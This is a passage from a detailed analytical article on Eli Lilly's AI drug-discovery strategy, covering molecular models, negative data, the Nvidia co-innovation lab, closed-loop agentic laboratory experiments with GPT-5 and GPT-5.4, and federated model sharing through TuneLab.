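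The most useful comparison for Lilly comes from three of its competitors. *From Benchmark to Bench* (Llompart, Guner and colleagues, 2026) replayed nine real lead-optimisation campaigns from GSK, Sanofi and AstraZeneca, hiding all but a handful of each project's compounds. An AI agent either invented molecules directly or ran REINVENT 4, a widely used specialist program. Neither method was consistently better. Six of the nine campaigns met their objective, and the outcome depended on the separate models that predicted each molecule's properties. In one GSK project, the desired solubility lay outside the range of the predictor's training data, and the campaign fell short. In one Sanofi project, the predictor's scores barely correlated with the measured activity of the hidden compounds.

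Those six successes are also predictions, since nobody made the new molecules, and each set-up ran only once. Still, the study weakens Fuchs's case against language models and strengthens his case for data. A general model may well take over proposing molecules, but predicting which proposals are any good still requires a large stock of measurements like Lilly's.

### "Tokenization of biology" and data factories

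Fuchs's remedy for the shortage is "the tokenization of biology at scale". Taken literally, this means choosing how to divide biological data into units a model can process. The choice is easy for DNA and proteins, which already have standard representations as sequences of letters. Chemists often write a small molecule as a line of text called a SMILES string, but one molecule can have several valid strings. Ethanol, for example, can be written as CCO or OCC. Bio-IT World's *Recursion, Novo Nordisk Release New Chemistry Foundation Model* (2024) points out that this can lead to inconsistencies.

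*mCLM* (2025) proposes larger tokens, each a building block that automated equipment can join to others. A model that builds molecules from these blocks should propose ones that chemists can make, but it cannot propose any that need a block outside its list. Cells have no natural set of tokens. Developers can treat each gene as a token and sort its activity into a few levels, but doing so loses information.

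Fuchs mostly uses the phrase more loosely, to mean producing biological data on an industrial scale. He wants "data factories", laboratories that run huge numbers of tests on molecules and cells outside the body. He told Buntz that the "artisanal approach has to be replaced by something much more industrialized." In an ordinary laboratory, a scientist designs an experiment to answer one question, and the next project uses a slightly different method. Both projects may get good answers, but their results do not combine well into a training set. A data factory puts every sample through the same procedure and records the conditions along with the result. Adaptyv sells a small-scale version, an automated service that produces one defined type of data, and used it to measure how strongly Claude's binders attached to their targets.

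Most training sets for molecular properties contain tens of thousands of examples, while those in other fields contain millions, according to *Introducing MolE* (Springer Nature Communities). At 2,000 molecules a year, Lilly's figure for a productive team, collecting 50,000 examples for one target would take 25 years. Lilly hopes automated laboratories will shorten that time.

Data factories will mostly produce data on whatever is cheapest to measure, such as binding, solubility and toxicity to cells in a dish, which all suit automation. Most drugs that fail in phase 2 do so because acting on the target doesn't help patients, which is much harder to test with automated experiments. A factory could therefore give Lilly much better molecules for the wrong targets.

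### What failed experiments are worth

Fuchs told Fierce Pharma that nobody can create an artificial scientist by training it on all the scientific literature, because "that would only be the experiments that were successful." Researchers call the missing part negative data, meaning records of molecules and experiments that failed.

Data on failed molecules helps a model learn what distinguishes them from those that work. If a developer trains a model on 10,000 published molecules that all bind to their target, the model can score 100% on that set by predicting "binds" for everything, which is useless to a chemist. Developers can add random molecules and assume that they do not bind, but the model may then learn only that drugs tend to be bigger than random molecules. The most instructive failures are near misses. When two molecules differ by a single atom and only one of them works, the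 model can learn from the pair which atom matters.

Benchmarks can have a similar bias. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that existing tests use charts and images chosen for scientific papers, while daily laboratory work is full of failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations.

Fuchs overstates how one-sided the public record is, because databases include many failures that papers leave out. To create one type of task, Han and colleagues took ten active and ten inactive molecules for each target from ChEMBL, a public database. Lilly's advantage is that its records are more extensive, and rivals cannot train on those it has never published. On the podcast, Fuchs listed decades of data on chemical reactions and toxicity as well as "all the molecules that didn't work".

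Old data can mislead a model, though. A company may have dropped a molecule because the market looked too small, and a model that treats this as a chemical failure will learn something false. Laboratory methods have also changed, so a result from 1990 may not be comparable with one from 2020. A company's records mostly cover the kinds of molecules its own scientists liked to make, so a model trained on Lilly's records will be least reliable on kinds Lilly has never worked with.

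### Diffusion models for proteins

Nvidia says Lilly planned to use LillyPod to train diffusion models for proteins, graph neural networks for small molecules, and foundation models for genomics. It gives no details of Lilly's versions, but the general designs are well known.

A protein diffusion model learns from the positions of the atoms in known proteins. During training, the developer mixes each set of positions with random noise:

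xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

Here x₀ is the real protein, ε is the noise and xₜ is the mixture. As the step t increases, aₜ falls from 1 to nearly 0. When aₜ is 0.81, for example, the mixture is 0.9 times the protein plus about 0.44 times the noise. The model receives only xₜ and t and estimates ε. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average squared error, ‖ε − estimate‖².

To create a protein, the model starts from pure noise, removes a little of what it estimates to be noise, and repeats this many times until a plausible shape remains. For a binder, it also receives the target's structure, so it can favour shapes that fit. Some models produce only the protein's backbone, and a second model then chooses the amino acids. Newer models such as ByteDance's *SeedProteo* (2025) place all the atoms. Nvidia's *Proteina-Complexa* uses flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion,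 in which the model learns which way to move at each point on the path from noise to protein.

Most designed proteins fail to bind their targets in laboratory tests, and success rates vary greatly between targets. In Anthropic's campaign, 40% of one model's designs bound to a protein called RBX1, but none of 90 designs was confirmed to bind to maltose-binding protein, whose smooth surface has few features to bind to. Computational designs also tend to be bundles of coils, because flat sheets are more likely to misfold or clump. A protein that does bind may still provoke an immune response or disappear from the blood too quickly to work as a drug.

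### Graph neural networks for small molecules

A graph neural network reads a molecule as a set of atoms connected by bonds. Each atom v starts with a list of numbers, hᵥ, which describes its element, charge and so on. In every round, each atom collects information from its neighbours and updates its own list:

new hᵥ = U(hᵥ, Σ M(hᵥ, hᵤ, eᵤᵥ))

The sum runs over every atom u bonded to v, and eᵤᵥ describes the bond. M and U are small networks whose parameters the model learns. After three rounds, each atom's list reflects everything within three bonds of it. The model then combines the lists to predict a property of the molecule, such as its solubility. Training reduces the gap between predictions and laboratory measurements.

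Since measurements are scarce, developers often first train a model on a task that doesn't require them. MolE, a Recursion model that reads the same kind of graph, is first trained to predict each atom's surroundings. Its developers can do this with millions of untested molecules, then adapt the model to the few thousand that have been tested. *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) describes the use of such predictors in place of tests of potency, ADMET and safety.

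Much simpler methods sometimes predict better than graph networks. *Do Larger Models Really Win in Drug Discovery?* (2026) compares one graph network, Ligandformer, with collections of decision trees that use standard chemical descriptions of each molecule. Ligandformer had a smaller error in predicting how readily a molecule dissolves in fat (0.54 against 0.63 for the best tree model). Its error was larger for solubility in water (0.96 against 0.84) and much larger for passage through a layer of gut cells (0.94 against 0.40). Decision trees run on an ordinary computer, so Lilly's unpublished measurements may be more valuable than its GPUs for predictions like these.

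These networks also fail in predictable ways. They can predict similar properties for two molecules that differ by one atom, even when that atom changes the properties greatly, and they become unreliable on molecules unlike those in their training data. A simple version represents which atoms are connected but not how they are arranged in space, so it cannot tell a molecule from its mirror image, even though the two can act differently in the body.

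### Genomics foundation models

Genomics models read DNA as text. The developer hides some of the letters, and the model estimates the probability of each possible letter from the surrounding sequence. Training minimises

−Σ log p(xᵢ | the visible letters)

where xᵢ is the true letter at hidden position i, so the model pays a heavy penalty when it gives the true letter a low probability. Other versions predict the next letter, exactly as a language model predicts the next token.

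The resulting probabilities can help researchers judge mutations. Suppose the model gives the usual letter at some position a 97% chance and a mutation 0.1%. The natural logarithm of the mutation's probability divided by the usual letter's is about −6.9, a low score that suggests the change has seldom survived natural selection. If patients with a disease often carry that mutation, the affected gene may be worth investigating as a target. Biohub has applied the same idea to proteins. Its ESMC model learned patterns from evolution, and a second model, ESMFold2, uses them to predict three-dimensional structures.

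Genomics models could matter more to Lilly than the other two kinds because choosing the wrong target is so expensive. But a mutation that is rare in evolution does not necessarily cause disease. Natural selection acts only weakly against mutations that cause diseases of old age, such as Alzheimer's, because most people have had their children before they fall ill. Stretches of DNA that switch a gene on can also lie hundreds of thousands of letters away from it, beyond what many models can process at once. And most genetic data come from people of European ancestry, so links between mutations and disease may not hold for everyone else.

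### Lilly's own tools and the new fragment

According to Buntz, Lilly is training its own foundation models on chemical, biological, clinical and manufacturing data. Technical descriptions of the company's design software are scarce. In a conference abstract, Zabolotna (2026) describes one tool, SAR-Gate, which builds on internal Lilly software and is far simpler than a foundation model. SAR stands for structure–activity relationship, the link between a molecule's shape and what it does.

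SAR-Gate cuts the molecules that a project has already tested at bonds that chemists know how to form, then estimates how much each piece contributes to the molecule's activity and other properties. It cuts up building blocks in the same way, so that it can compare untried pieces with tested ones and propose new molecules. The method assumes that each piece contributes independently, so if one change doubles a molecule's potency and another triples it, the predicted gain from both together is sixfold. That often works for routine improvements, but it fails when two pieces interfere with each other. The tool also stays within the range of chemistry that the project has explored.

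Fuchs is more excited about unexpected results from the models. He told Buntz in January 2026 that "the AI came up with a new motif, a new fragment" that improved a molecule's properties. Buntz reported in June that a foundation model built at Lilly had helped design a promising small-molecule candidate, and that the fragment came from the model. Lilly's chemists are now using the same fragment in molecules for other targets.

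This is the only concrete case Lilly cites. The most persuasive part is that chemists reused the fragment on other targets, because they can make only a limited number of molecules a year and would be unlikely to spend that effort on a fragment they thought worthless. But Fuchs has not named the target or disease, shown the fragment, or said which properties improved and by how much. He also has not said how far the candidate has progressed or whether the fragment has worked on any of the other targets. Without the structure, outside chemists cannot judge whether the fragment is new to chemistry or only new to Lilly.

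The supercomputer, LillyPod, probably contributed little to the fragment either. Fuchs had already mentioned internal models that proposed motifs "the chemists haven't thought about before" on the 2025 podcast, and he described the fragment to Buntz a month before LillyPod opened. If he meant the same work both times, Lilly did it with far fewer GPUs.

Fuchs compares such molecules to Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo program played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human professional choosing the move at about one in ten thousand. Commentators first thought it was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. The comparison holds in that both systems suggested something experts had not considered. But Go has exact rules, so AlphaGo could play against itself and learn the true result of every game. A chemistry model cannot test its suggestions this way, and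 it may take ten years and a phase 3 trial to find out whether a fragment it suggested was a good choice.

### Two thousand tests and billions of predictions

Fuchs told Buntz that there are more potential drug-like small molecules than particles in the known universe, which is far off by the usual estimates. Chemists generally put the number of drug-like molecules at around 10⁶⁰, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms, and many more particles if photons are counted. A looser definition that allows larger molecules would raise the first number, but many of those molecules would be too big to make good pills. The solar system is a fairer comparison, since drug-like molecules outnumber its atoms by roughly a thousand to one.

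The error does not affect his point. A computer that checked a billion molecules a second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10²⁷ by now. Nobody can check every possible molecule, so researchers need a model to narrow the search.

Lilly prefers to compare the 2,000 or so tests a team runs each year with LillyPod's billions of predictions. Yue Wang Webster, who runs informatics for Lilly's research and development, said that the supercomputer "just breaks the physical limit" of the laboratory. But somebody still has to make the molecules, and the limit on how many can be made has not changed.

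How much the predictions help depends on their accuracy. Suppose a team has a billion candidate molecules, of which 10,000, or one in 100,000, are active. A model with a sensitivity of 80% correctly flags 8,000 of them. If its specificity is 99.9%, it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the inactive molecules, which is about a million. Only about 0.8% of the flagged molecules are therefore active.

If the team tests 2,000 flagged molecules chosen at random, it should find about 16 that are active. If it chose them from the whole billion instead, it would expect to find 0.02, or one active molecule in 50 years of work. The model makes the laboratory almost 800 times as productive, even though more than 99% of the molecules it flags are inactive.

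The result is very sensitive to the rate of false alarms, as the table shows for a sensitivity of 80% throughout.

| Specificity | False alarms | Share of flagged molecules that are active | Active molecules found in 2,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 million | 0.08% | 1.6 |
| 99.9% | 1 million | 0.8% | 16 |
| 99.99% | 100,000 | 7.4% | 148 |

Adding candidates makes no difference in this example, because with ten billion molecules the active ones and the false alarms both increase tenfold, and 2,000 tests still find 16 active molecules. Halving the sensitivity to 40% would roughly halve the number the team finds, while cutting false alarms by a factor of ten would multiply it by about nine. Lilly would therefore gain more from a better model than from a longer list. Its negative data should help improve the model, since a model learns to avoid false alarms by training on molecules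 that failed.

Comparing the model with random choice also makes it look better than it is. Chemists usually choose their 2,000 molecules by varying a compound that already shows some activity, so their success rate is far higher than one in 100,000. A fair trial would give chemists and the model the same number of laboratory tests for the same target and count the useful molecules each produced.

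In practice, a team would rank the candidates and test the highest-scoring ones instead of drawing at random from the flagged molecules. If the scores are reliable, this can beat 16 by a long way, and a longer list then helps because its best molecules are better. But the highest scores in a list of a billion include the model's worst overestimates, which are most likely for molecules unlike anything in its training data. Llompart and colleagues saw this weakness in the competitors' projects, where predictions became less accurate as the agent moved into unfamiliar chemistry.

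## The Nvidia laboratory and automated "agentic" experiments

When a model's predictions get worse in unfamiliar chemistry, the obvious remedy is to make and measure some of the unfamiliar molecules. Lilly wants machines to do this around the clock and is setting up a laboratory with Nvidia near San Francisco to work out how.

### The agreement with Nvidia

Lilly and Nvidia announced their "co-innovation lab" on 12 January 2026 at the J.P. Morgan Healthcare Conference. According to NVIDIA (2026), they will jointly invest up to $1 billion over five years in "talent, infrastructure and compute". Lilly's scientists and Nvidia's engineers will share one site and use BioNeMo, Nvidia's software platform for biology and drug discovery. BioNeMo includes ready-made models, tools for training new ones and programs that process chemical data. One of its models, ReaSyn v2, helps ensure that chemists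 can make the molecules AI designs.

The companies said in the announcement's opening summary that the laboratory would run on Vera Rubin, the newer hardware that BMS has ordered. Further down, they said only that they intended to use the hardware.

Fierce Biotech's *Lilly, Nvidia tag on partnership with new AI co-innovation lab, $1B investment* (2026) put the commitment at "more than $1 billion", but the companies themselves said "up to", which sets a maximum and no minimum. They have not disclosed how they will split the cost. Some of it may not be cash, since Kimberly Powell, who runs Nvidia's healthcare business, said Nvidia's contribution would include capacity on DGX Cloud, its rented computing service. She also said both companies were committing additional resources, so the money should come on top of what Lilly spent on LillyPod.

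Even the full $1 billion averages only $200 million a year over five years. The total is less than 40% of what Deloitte estimates a large drugmaker spends on one new drug.

Powell expected the site to open in South San Francisco by the end of March 2026. TechTarget reported that the address was undisclosed. It is unclear whether the site opened on time. The companies named no director in January and do not appear to have published any results from the laboratory since.

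### What each company gets out of it

Fuchs told Buntz that Nvidia brings people "used to building very large foundational frontier models", while Lilly brings expertise in AI for drug discovery. Lilly also supplies the laboratories, and in return it gets to work daily with engineers whom a drugmaker in Indianapolis might struggle to hire. In Salian's *CEOs of NVIDIA and Lilly Share ‘Blueprint for What Is Possible’*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the Nvidia laboratory will be large enough to attract people who want to spend their careers between drug discovery and computer science.

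In BioPharma Dive's *Why Big Pharma is chasing the industry’s most-powerful supercomputer* (2026), Nvidia's Rory Kelleher said that "agents require compute" and that a company with more computing can run more of them. If agents prove useful in Lilly's laboratories, other drugmakers will want chips to run their own, so Lilly's work also serves as a showcase for Nvidia.

Nvidia is already selling the same idea elsewhere. On the day of the Lilly announcement, NVIDIA (2026) described a partnership with Thermo Fisher, a maker of scientific instruments, to build laboratories that write their own procedures and run experiments without continuous supervision. Other drugmakers had tried the approach with Nvidia before Lilly. *Lilly and NVIDIA unveil $1B co-innovation lab in South San Francisco* (Buntz, 2026) lists earlier Nvidia partnerships across the industry. In one from 2023, Roche's subsidiary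 Genentech feeds experimental results back into its models, a method it calls a "lab-in-a-loop".

In the January announcement, the companies did not say who would own the models they train together, or whether Nvidia's engineers could use what they learn when working for Lilly's competitors. If they can, Lilly could lose some of its advantage even while keeping all its data private, because knowing which methods work is also valuable.

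### How a continuous learning system works

The laboratory's first project is a "continuous learning system" that connects Lilly's "agentic wet labs" with computational dry labs. The companies' wording suggests the agentic labs already existed in January 2026, but Buntz, who interviewed Fuchs that month, described them as something Lilly was planning.

The companies have published few technical details, but systems of this kind generally repeat the same cycle:

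1. Scientists set a goal, such as a molecule that binds tightly to a target, dissolves in water and does not harm cells.
2. A model proposes molecules and predicts their properties, with an estimate of how uncertain each prediction is.
3. A selection rule picks which molecules to test, and scientists approve the batch.
4. Machines make the molecules, purify them and measure their properties.
5. The results, including the failures, go into the training data, and the retrained model proposes the next batch.

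The selection rule matters because the laboratory can test only a tiny share of what the model proposes. A standard rule gives each molecule x a score:

a(x) = μ(x) + κσ(x)

Here μ(x) is the predicted value, σ(x) is the uncertainty of that prediction, and κ is a number that scientists choose. A higher κ favours molecules with more uncertain predictions.

Suppose the model predicts how strongly two molecules bind, on a scale where each extra point means binding ten times as strong. It predicts 6.6 ± 0.8 for molecule A and 7.0 ± 0.2 for molecule B. With κ = 1, A scores 7.4 (6.6 + 0.8) and B scores 7.2 (7.0 + 0.2), so the laboratory tests A first even though B has the higher predicted strength. A ranks first only when κ is above about 0.67. With κ = 0, uncertainty doesn't affect the score, and the laboratory tests B first.

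Choosing A, the molecule with the worse prediction, makes sense if the project needs something much better than either estimate. For example, if it needs a score of 8.0 and prediction errors follow a bell curve, A has about a 4% chance of reaching it, while B's chance is less than one in a million. Testing A also provides more new information for the model, since the result for B is already nearly known.

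Now suppose the laboratory measures A at 6.3, in a test with a typical error of 0.3. The system combines the prediction and the measurement, giving more weight to the more precise one, and arrives at about 6.3 ± 0.3. A's score falls to 6.6, and B becomes the next candidate to test. The measurement also changes the predictions for molecules similar to A, so a single test can move many candidates up or down the list.

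Lilly has not published its own rule. It would have to choose varied batches, because laboratories usually test many samples at once and the highest-scoring molecules may be near copies of one another. It would also have to balance the many measures on which a drug must do well, some of which conflict. Finally, the rule relies on accurate estimates of uncertainty. An overconfident model will assign a small σ to molecules unlike those in its training data, and the laboratory may never test them.

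### What an agent adds to a robot

This cycle does not require AI agents, because robots can follow fixed instructions and a statistical program can choose the next experiment by a rule like the one above. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) describes one such system, Flex-Cat, which combined automated pressure equipment with a statistical optimiser and ran 680 experiments on catalysts. Such programs are usually limited to the ingredients and settings that people have listed for them.

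*Nvidia bets on agentic AI to turbocharge biotech discovery* (Kerravala, 2026) describes an agent as a language model inside a "harness", software that manages its tools, memory, security rules and multi-step tasks. An agent can read papers, suggest an ingredient that nobody listed, turn a request in plain English into instructions for a machine, and record its reasons. In June 2026 Nvidia released the BioNeMo Agent Toolkit, which packages scientific programs for general-purpose agents to use.

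Agents may also help with jobs that laboratories do too rarely to automate in the usual way. *AgentChemist* (2026) presents a robotic platform for such jobs. The platform treats an experiment as a series of defined states, monitors the reaction and determines when to move to the next state. The tests covered weighing solids and titration, in which a chemist adds one solution to another until a reaction is complete. The platform ran for up to eight hours without human help. Both tasks are routine for a trained technician, so the tests are better evidence of the system's reliability than of its scientific judgement.

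AutoLabs, from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, translates a chemist's request into a procedure for a liquid-handling robot. It breaks the request into steps, calculates the quantities and checks its own work. Its developers compared 20 versions of the system on five benchmark experiments. This is a useful test of whether agents can carry out a chemist's plan correctly, but not of whether they can come up with a good plan themselves.

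### Lilly's earlier robotic laboratory

Lilly was already pursuing a closed loop in January 2020, when it opened the Lilly Life Sciences Studio in San Diego. Lilly designed the laboratory as part of a $90 million expansion there, and Strateos supplied the software that ran it. Pharma Manufacturing's *Lilly opens remote-controlled robotic lab* (2020) reports that Strateos had formed the year before from a merger of Transcriptic and 3Scan, and that it would also give outside researchers access.

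Eli Lilly (2020) described the laboratory as a "closed-loop system" for designing, making, testing and analysing molecules. Its 11,500 square feet of automated equipment covered synthesis, purification, analysis and sample handling. Muenz reports in *Innovations in Lab Automation* that scientists could control their experiments from anywhere in the world through a web page.

It is unclear what became of the San Diego laboratory or how much time it saved Lilly's chemists. Knowing this would help in judging the new plan, because the promises of 2020 and 2026 are very similar. The main difference is that models would pick the experiments for scientists to approve, whereas in San Diego scientists picked the experiments and robots carried them out. This change will speed up research only if choosing experiments was what slowed it down.

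### GPT-5 in an automated laboratory

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, which runs a "cloud laboratory" in Boston that customers control through software, have published a detailed account of a similar loop. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes how Smith, Wong and colleagues asked the language model GPT-5 to find cheaper ways to make proteins without living cells. In this method, scientists break open bacteria and mix the contents with DNA, salts, sugars and other ingredients, and the mixture produces the protein that the DNA encodes. The team used a protein that glows green so that a machine could measure the yield by its brightness.

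GPT-5 designed plates with 384 wells. Each plate held four copies of each of 78 mixtures, plus reference samples. Software checked that the equipment could carry out each design, robots ran the experiment, and the results went back to GPT-5 for the next round. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports a total of more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. Smith and colleagues count 480 plates and 29,527 mixtures in the six main rounds, which took six months. Their counts for the separate rounds, shown below, add up to slightly fewer mixtures.

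| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 started with no examples or data |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Some of the extra ingredients GPT-5 had asked for |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Better DNA and bacterial extract, internet access, analysis software, more detailed data, another team's paper |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Much the same set-up as round 3 |
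| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Experts' criteria for scoring GPT-5's reasoning |

The best mixture produced the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the best published recipe, which cost $698 a gram. It also yielded 27% more protein, 3.04 grams a litre compared with 2.39.

GPT-5 was responsible for only part of this. The bacterial extract and the DNA made up more than 90% of the cost of the older recipe, and the robots put a fixed amount of each into every well, a sixth less extract and about 42% less DNA than before. At the published costs, this change alone would account for about half of the total saving, bringing the cost down to about $560 a gram, if the yield stayed the same. GPT-5's choice of other ingredients probably helped keep the yield up with less of both, but the better extract and DNA that Ginkgo's staff introduced before round 3 may also have helped. Performance jumped in that round,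 but the team had changed so many things at once that nobody can tell which mattered most.

Smith and colleagues also took the older recipe's results from the published paper instead of testing that recipe alongside their own. They did not report a run in which an ordinary statistical optimiser had the same equipment and number of tests, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the language model's knowledge and how much from testing nearly 30,000 mixtures.

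Some evidence suggests that the knowledge helped. GPT-5 had suggested several of the cheaper ingredients critical to the other group's success, including ribose, before the team gave it that group's paper. An optimiser restricted to the original list could not have suggested them.

Comparisons between whole systems are rare in this field. *ChemWorld* (2026), which proposes simulated chemistry experiments for testing agents, notes that samples, access to instruments and waiting times limit how often researchers can repeat physical experiments under matched conditions. A second six-month campaign in Boston would have shown how much of the result was luck, but it would have used hundreds more plates.

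### An agent that improved a chemical reaction

OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes work that is closer to what Lilly's chemists do than making a glowing protein is. OpenAI connected a later model, GPT-5.4, to an automated laboratory run by the company Molecule.one and asked the model to improve important types of reaction.

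The system generated and ranked thousands of proposals. Chemists reviewed the highest-ranked ones and picked four to test. The most promising concerned Chan–Lam coupling, a reaction that joins carbon to nitrogen. The reaction works poorly with primary sulfonamides, molecules useful for making medicines. GPT-5.4 suggested adding a mild oxidant such as TEMPO, which surprised the chemists.

The laboratory ran 10,080 reactions in two cycles. The average yield (the share of the theoretical maximum that a reaction produces) rose from 16.6% to 25.2%, and the share of reactions yielding more than 30% rose from 15.6% to 37.5%. Chemists then repeated 14 representative reactions by hand at a larger scale, and the additive improved 11 of them, eight more than twofold. Of the other three proposals, experiments supported two and disproved one.

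The manual repeats make this result more convincing than the robot's measurements alone would. The improvement is still modest, since more than 60% of the reactions yielded 30% or less even with the additive. No other laboratory had reproduced the result when OpenAI published it.

The last three rounds of experiments at Ginkgo took two months, or about three weeks each. Two cycles with Molecule.one took three months, including the time spent choosing proposals. Lilly and Nvidia promise experiments "24/7", and Ricks said of the plan that "Machines are made to work day and night". But even with experiments running continuously, the model can still end up being updated only once every few weeks if each update requires a whole batch of results.

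### Where the loop breaks down

A drug-discovery loop has to make each molecule before testing it. The Ginkgo experiment avoided this step by mixing ingredients that people had bought or prepared. Many new molecules need several reactions in a row, and if a route has five steps that each work 80% of the time, only about a third of the molecules reach the test. The system has to record a failed synthesis separately from a molecule that did not bind. Otherwise, the retrained model will avoid molecules that might have been excellent. Even with correct records, the training data will gradually fill up with molecules that are easy to make, because the laboratory can measure only those.

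Measurements can also be too noisy to learn from. In Ginkgo's first round, copies of the same mixture on one plate varied by more than 40%, according to GPT-5's notes. Averaging four copies halves that error to about 20%, which is still too much to distinguish two mixtures that differ by 10%. Ginkgo's staff diluted some ingredients and changed others so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, which reduced the typical variation to 17%. Conditions also differed between plates. Most reactions ran for 20 hours, but some ran for up to 30 when the laboratory was busy, and others ran for six hours with shaking.

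Noise is especially harmful in a system that looks for the highest values, because the best results among thousands will include some that were merely lucky. A model that trains on those will propose more candidates like them. Smith and colleagues therefore retested their best mixtures before announcing a winner, which is slower but hard to avoid.

A precise test may still measure the wrong thing. The mixture that produced protein for $422 a gram did so in small tubes filled by hand. In the robots' plates, where less oxygen reaches the liquid, it yielded 0.29 grams a litre, about a tenth as much as in the tubes. Of the six top mixtures that Smith and colleagues list, it was the cheapest in tubes but had the lowest yield in plates.

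If moving from a plate to a tube can reverse a ranking, moving from a plate to a patient certainly can. A continuous learning system, like a data factory, depends on quick tests because phase 2 trials take too long. Running the system faster will not help patients if those tests reveal little about their disease.

Agents also introduce their own mistakes. *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, 2026) describes a chemistry agent that made a small error in routine work on a molecule's safety and then carried on. Such an error can affect which tools the agent uses next, what evidence it considers and its final decision. Small error rates add up over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 50 steps without a mistake only about 60% of the time, unless something catches its errors.

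Ginkgo's checking software caught most of the faulty designs. GPT-5 had to produce twice as many designs as the team needed because some did not pass. Of the 480 plates that the robots ran, Smith and colleagues found two with fundamental flaws. On one, GPT-5 had changed the volume of a required ingredient to make room for others, and the wells ended up too full. On the other, it made an error converting units that left only glucose and ribose in every well. A biologist would have seen that this mixture could not produce protein, but the software checked only whether the robots could carry out the design.

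People did much more than load the machines. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robots' procedures and tested ingredients by hand. In the work with Molecule.one, chemists removed a solvent from the plan because they feared it would react with some of the oxidants. Lilly's scientists are also supposed to stay involved, which limits how much the company can gain from running experiments at night. The machines may stand idle until morning if an expert has to approve every batch, but without checks they may run useless experiments all night.

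Smith and colleagues tried using a second language model as the expert. It played the role of a principal investigator, the scientist in charge of a laboratory, and criticised and scored GPT-5's designs in the first three rounds. The best mixtures came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs. The team then dropped the scoring for two rounds, and costs kept falling.

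## Sharing models with biotechs and buying from AI companies

Lilly is building its own molecule models and working on automated experiments with Nvidia, but it also gets much of its AI from smaller companies. Fuchs said on Inside the ICE House, the Intercontinental Exchange podcast, that his rule is to "buy what accelerates us and build what differentiates us."

Fuchs said Lilly's data sometimes sets it apart. No supplier can train a model on Lilly's unpublished experiments, so Lilly has a reason to train such models itself. If an outside company can do a job just as well, Fuchs would much rather partner with it. Lilly also runs incubators for startups, invests in many of them and sometimes buys one.

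By this rule, it is worth building a model that predicts toxicity from Lilly's own tests and buying antibody-design software that anyone can license. The rule is harder to apply to the many tasks between these clear cases. Fuchs described to Buntz dedicated models for tasks ranging from choosing targets to planning trials, and Lilly has unusual data for only some of them.

Lilly also built models from its most distinctive data and then let other companies use them, which doesn't follow from the rule.

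### What TuneLab offers

Lilly launched TuneLab, its platform for sharing models with biotechs, on 9 September 2025. Lilly trained the models on its preclinical data, including tests of how drugs move through the body and how safe they are. The company estimates that the data, which cover hundreds of thousands of molecules, cost over $1 billion to obtain (*Lilly launches TuneLab platform*, 2025).

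TuneLab's first release had 18 models, some for the properties of small molecules and others for assessing antibodies, according to Drug Discovery News' *Eli Lilly's AI platform could boost biotechs' productivity with a catch*. Rhino Federated Computing, which supplies the underlying software, put the number at 16, according to Buntz (2025) in *Lilly launches TuneLab, sharing AI drug-discovery models with biotechs*. Rhino's system uses FLARE, Nvidia's toolkit for training one model on data held in many places.

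Selected biotechs pay nothing, and Lilly asks for no intellectual property in return, but they must contribute training data. The models learn from each company's data on that company's own machines, so the biotechs don't have to send Lilly their files. A third party hosts the platform.

Lilly also plans to offer models of how small molecules behave in a living body, available only through TuneLab. The drug-discovery company insitro is developing such models from Lilly's data. According to Goodwin (2025), the law firm that advised insitro, both companies and their partners will be able to use them. These could be the most useful models on the platform, since a molecule that does well in a dish may break down within minutes in an animal.

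### A round of federated learning

TuneLab uses federated learning, which lets several data owners train a shared model without sharing their data. In each round, a central server sends every participant the same model. Each participant trains its copy on data about its own molecules and sends back only the resulting changes to the model's parameters. The server averages these changes, applies the result to the shared model and sends out the new version.

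The usual average gives more weight to participants with more data:

w = Σ (nₖ/N) wₖ

Here wₖ is the change that participant k proposes for one parameter, nₖ is the number of molecules it trained on, and N is the total for all participants. Suppose firms A, B and C have 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 molecules and propose changes of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1:

w = (0.1 × 0.2) + (0.3 × 0.4) + (0.6 × 0.1) = 0.02 + 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.20

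If the parameter was 1.50, it moves to 1.70 for all three firms. A plain average would have moved it by about 0.23, because it would have given firm B's large change the same weight as firm C's small one. The server repeats this calculation for every parameter, and training takes many rounds.

Participants can train for a while before sharing their changes, which reduces communication but tends to produce a worse model. The MELLODDY project, in which ten large drugmakers trained shared models from 2019 to 2022, instead combined the changes after every training step. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes the project's platform. One pass through the data took between 1.7 and 12.9 hours, and a model typically needed about 20 passes, so a training run could last from a day and a half to nearly 11 days.

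On a platform like TuneLab, where one participant is far larger than the rest, weighting by data means that a small company can hardly move the shared model towards its own chemistry. If Lilly's data counted as 300,000 molecules and 50 biotechs had 1,000 each, one biotech would have about 0.3% of the weight, and all 50 together would have 14%. A small company may gain more from fine-tuning, which means training the shared model further on its own molecules.

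MELLODDY's partners tested weightings that gave smaller contributors more influence, but weighting every data point equally produced a better shared model. Lilly does not appear to have published TuneLab's weighting rule.

### What the updates can give away

A company computes its model update from its molecules, so the update carries some information about them even though it doesn't contain the molecules themselves. MELLODDY's models take each molecule as input in the form of a fingerprint, a long row of ones and zeros that records which small chemical patterns the molecule contains. During a training step, the parameters attached to a pattern change only if some molecule in that step's batch has the pattern. Anyone who sees a single company's update can therefore infer a good deal about the molecules in the batch.

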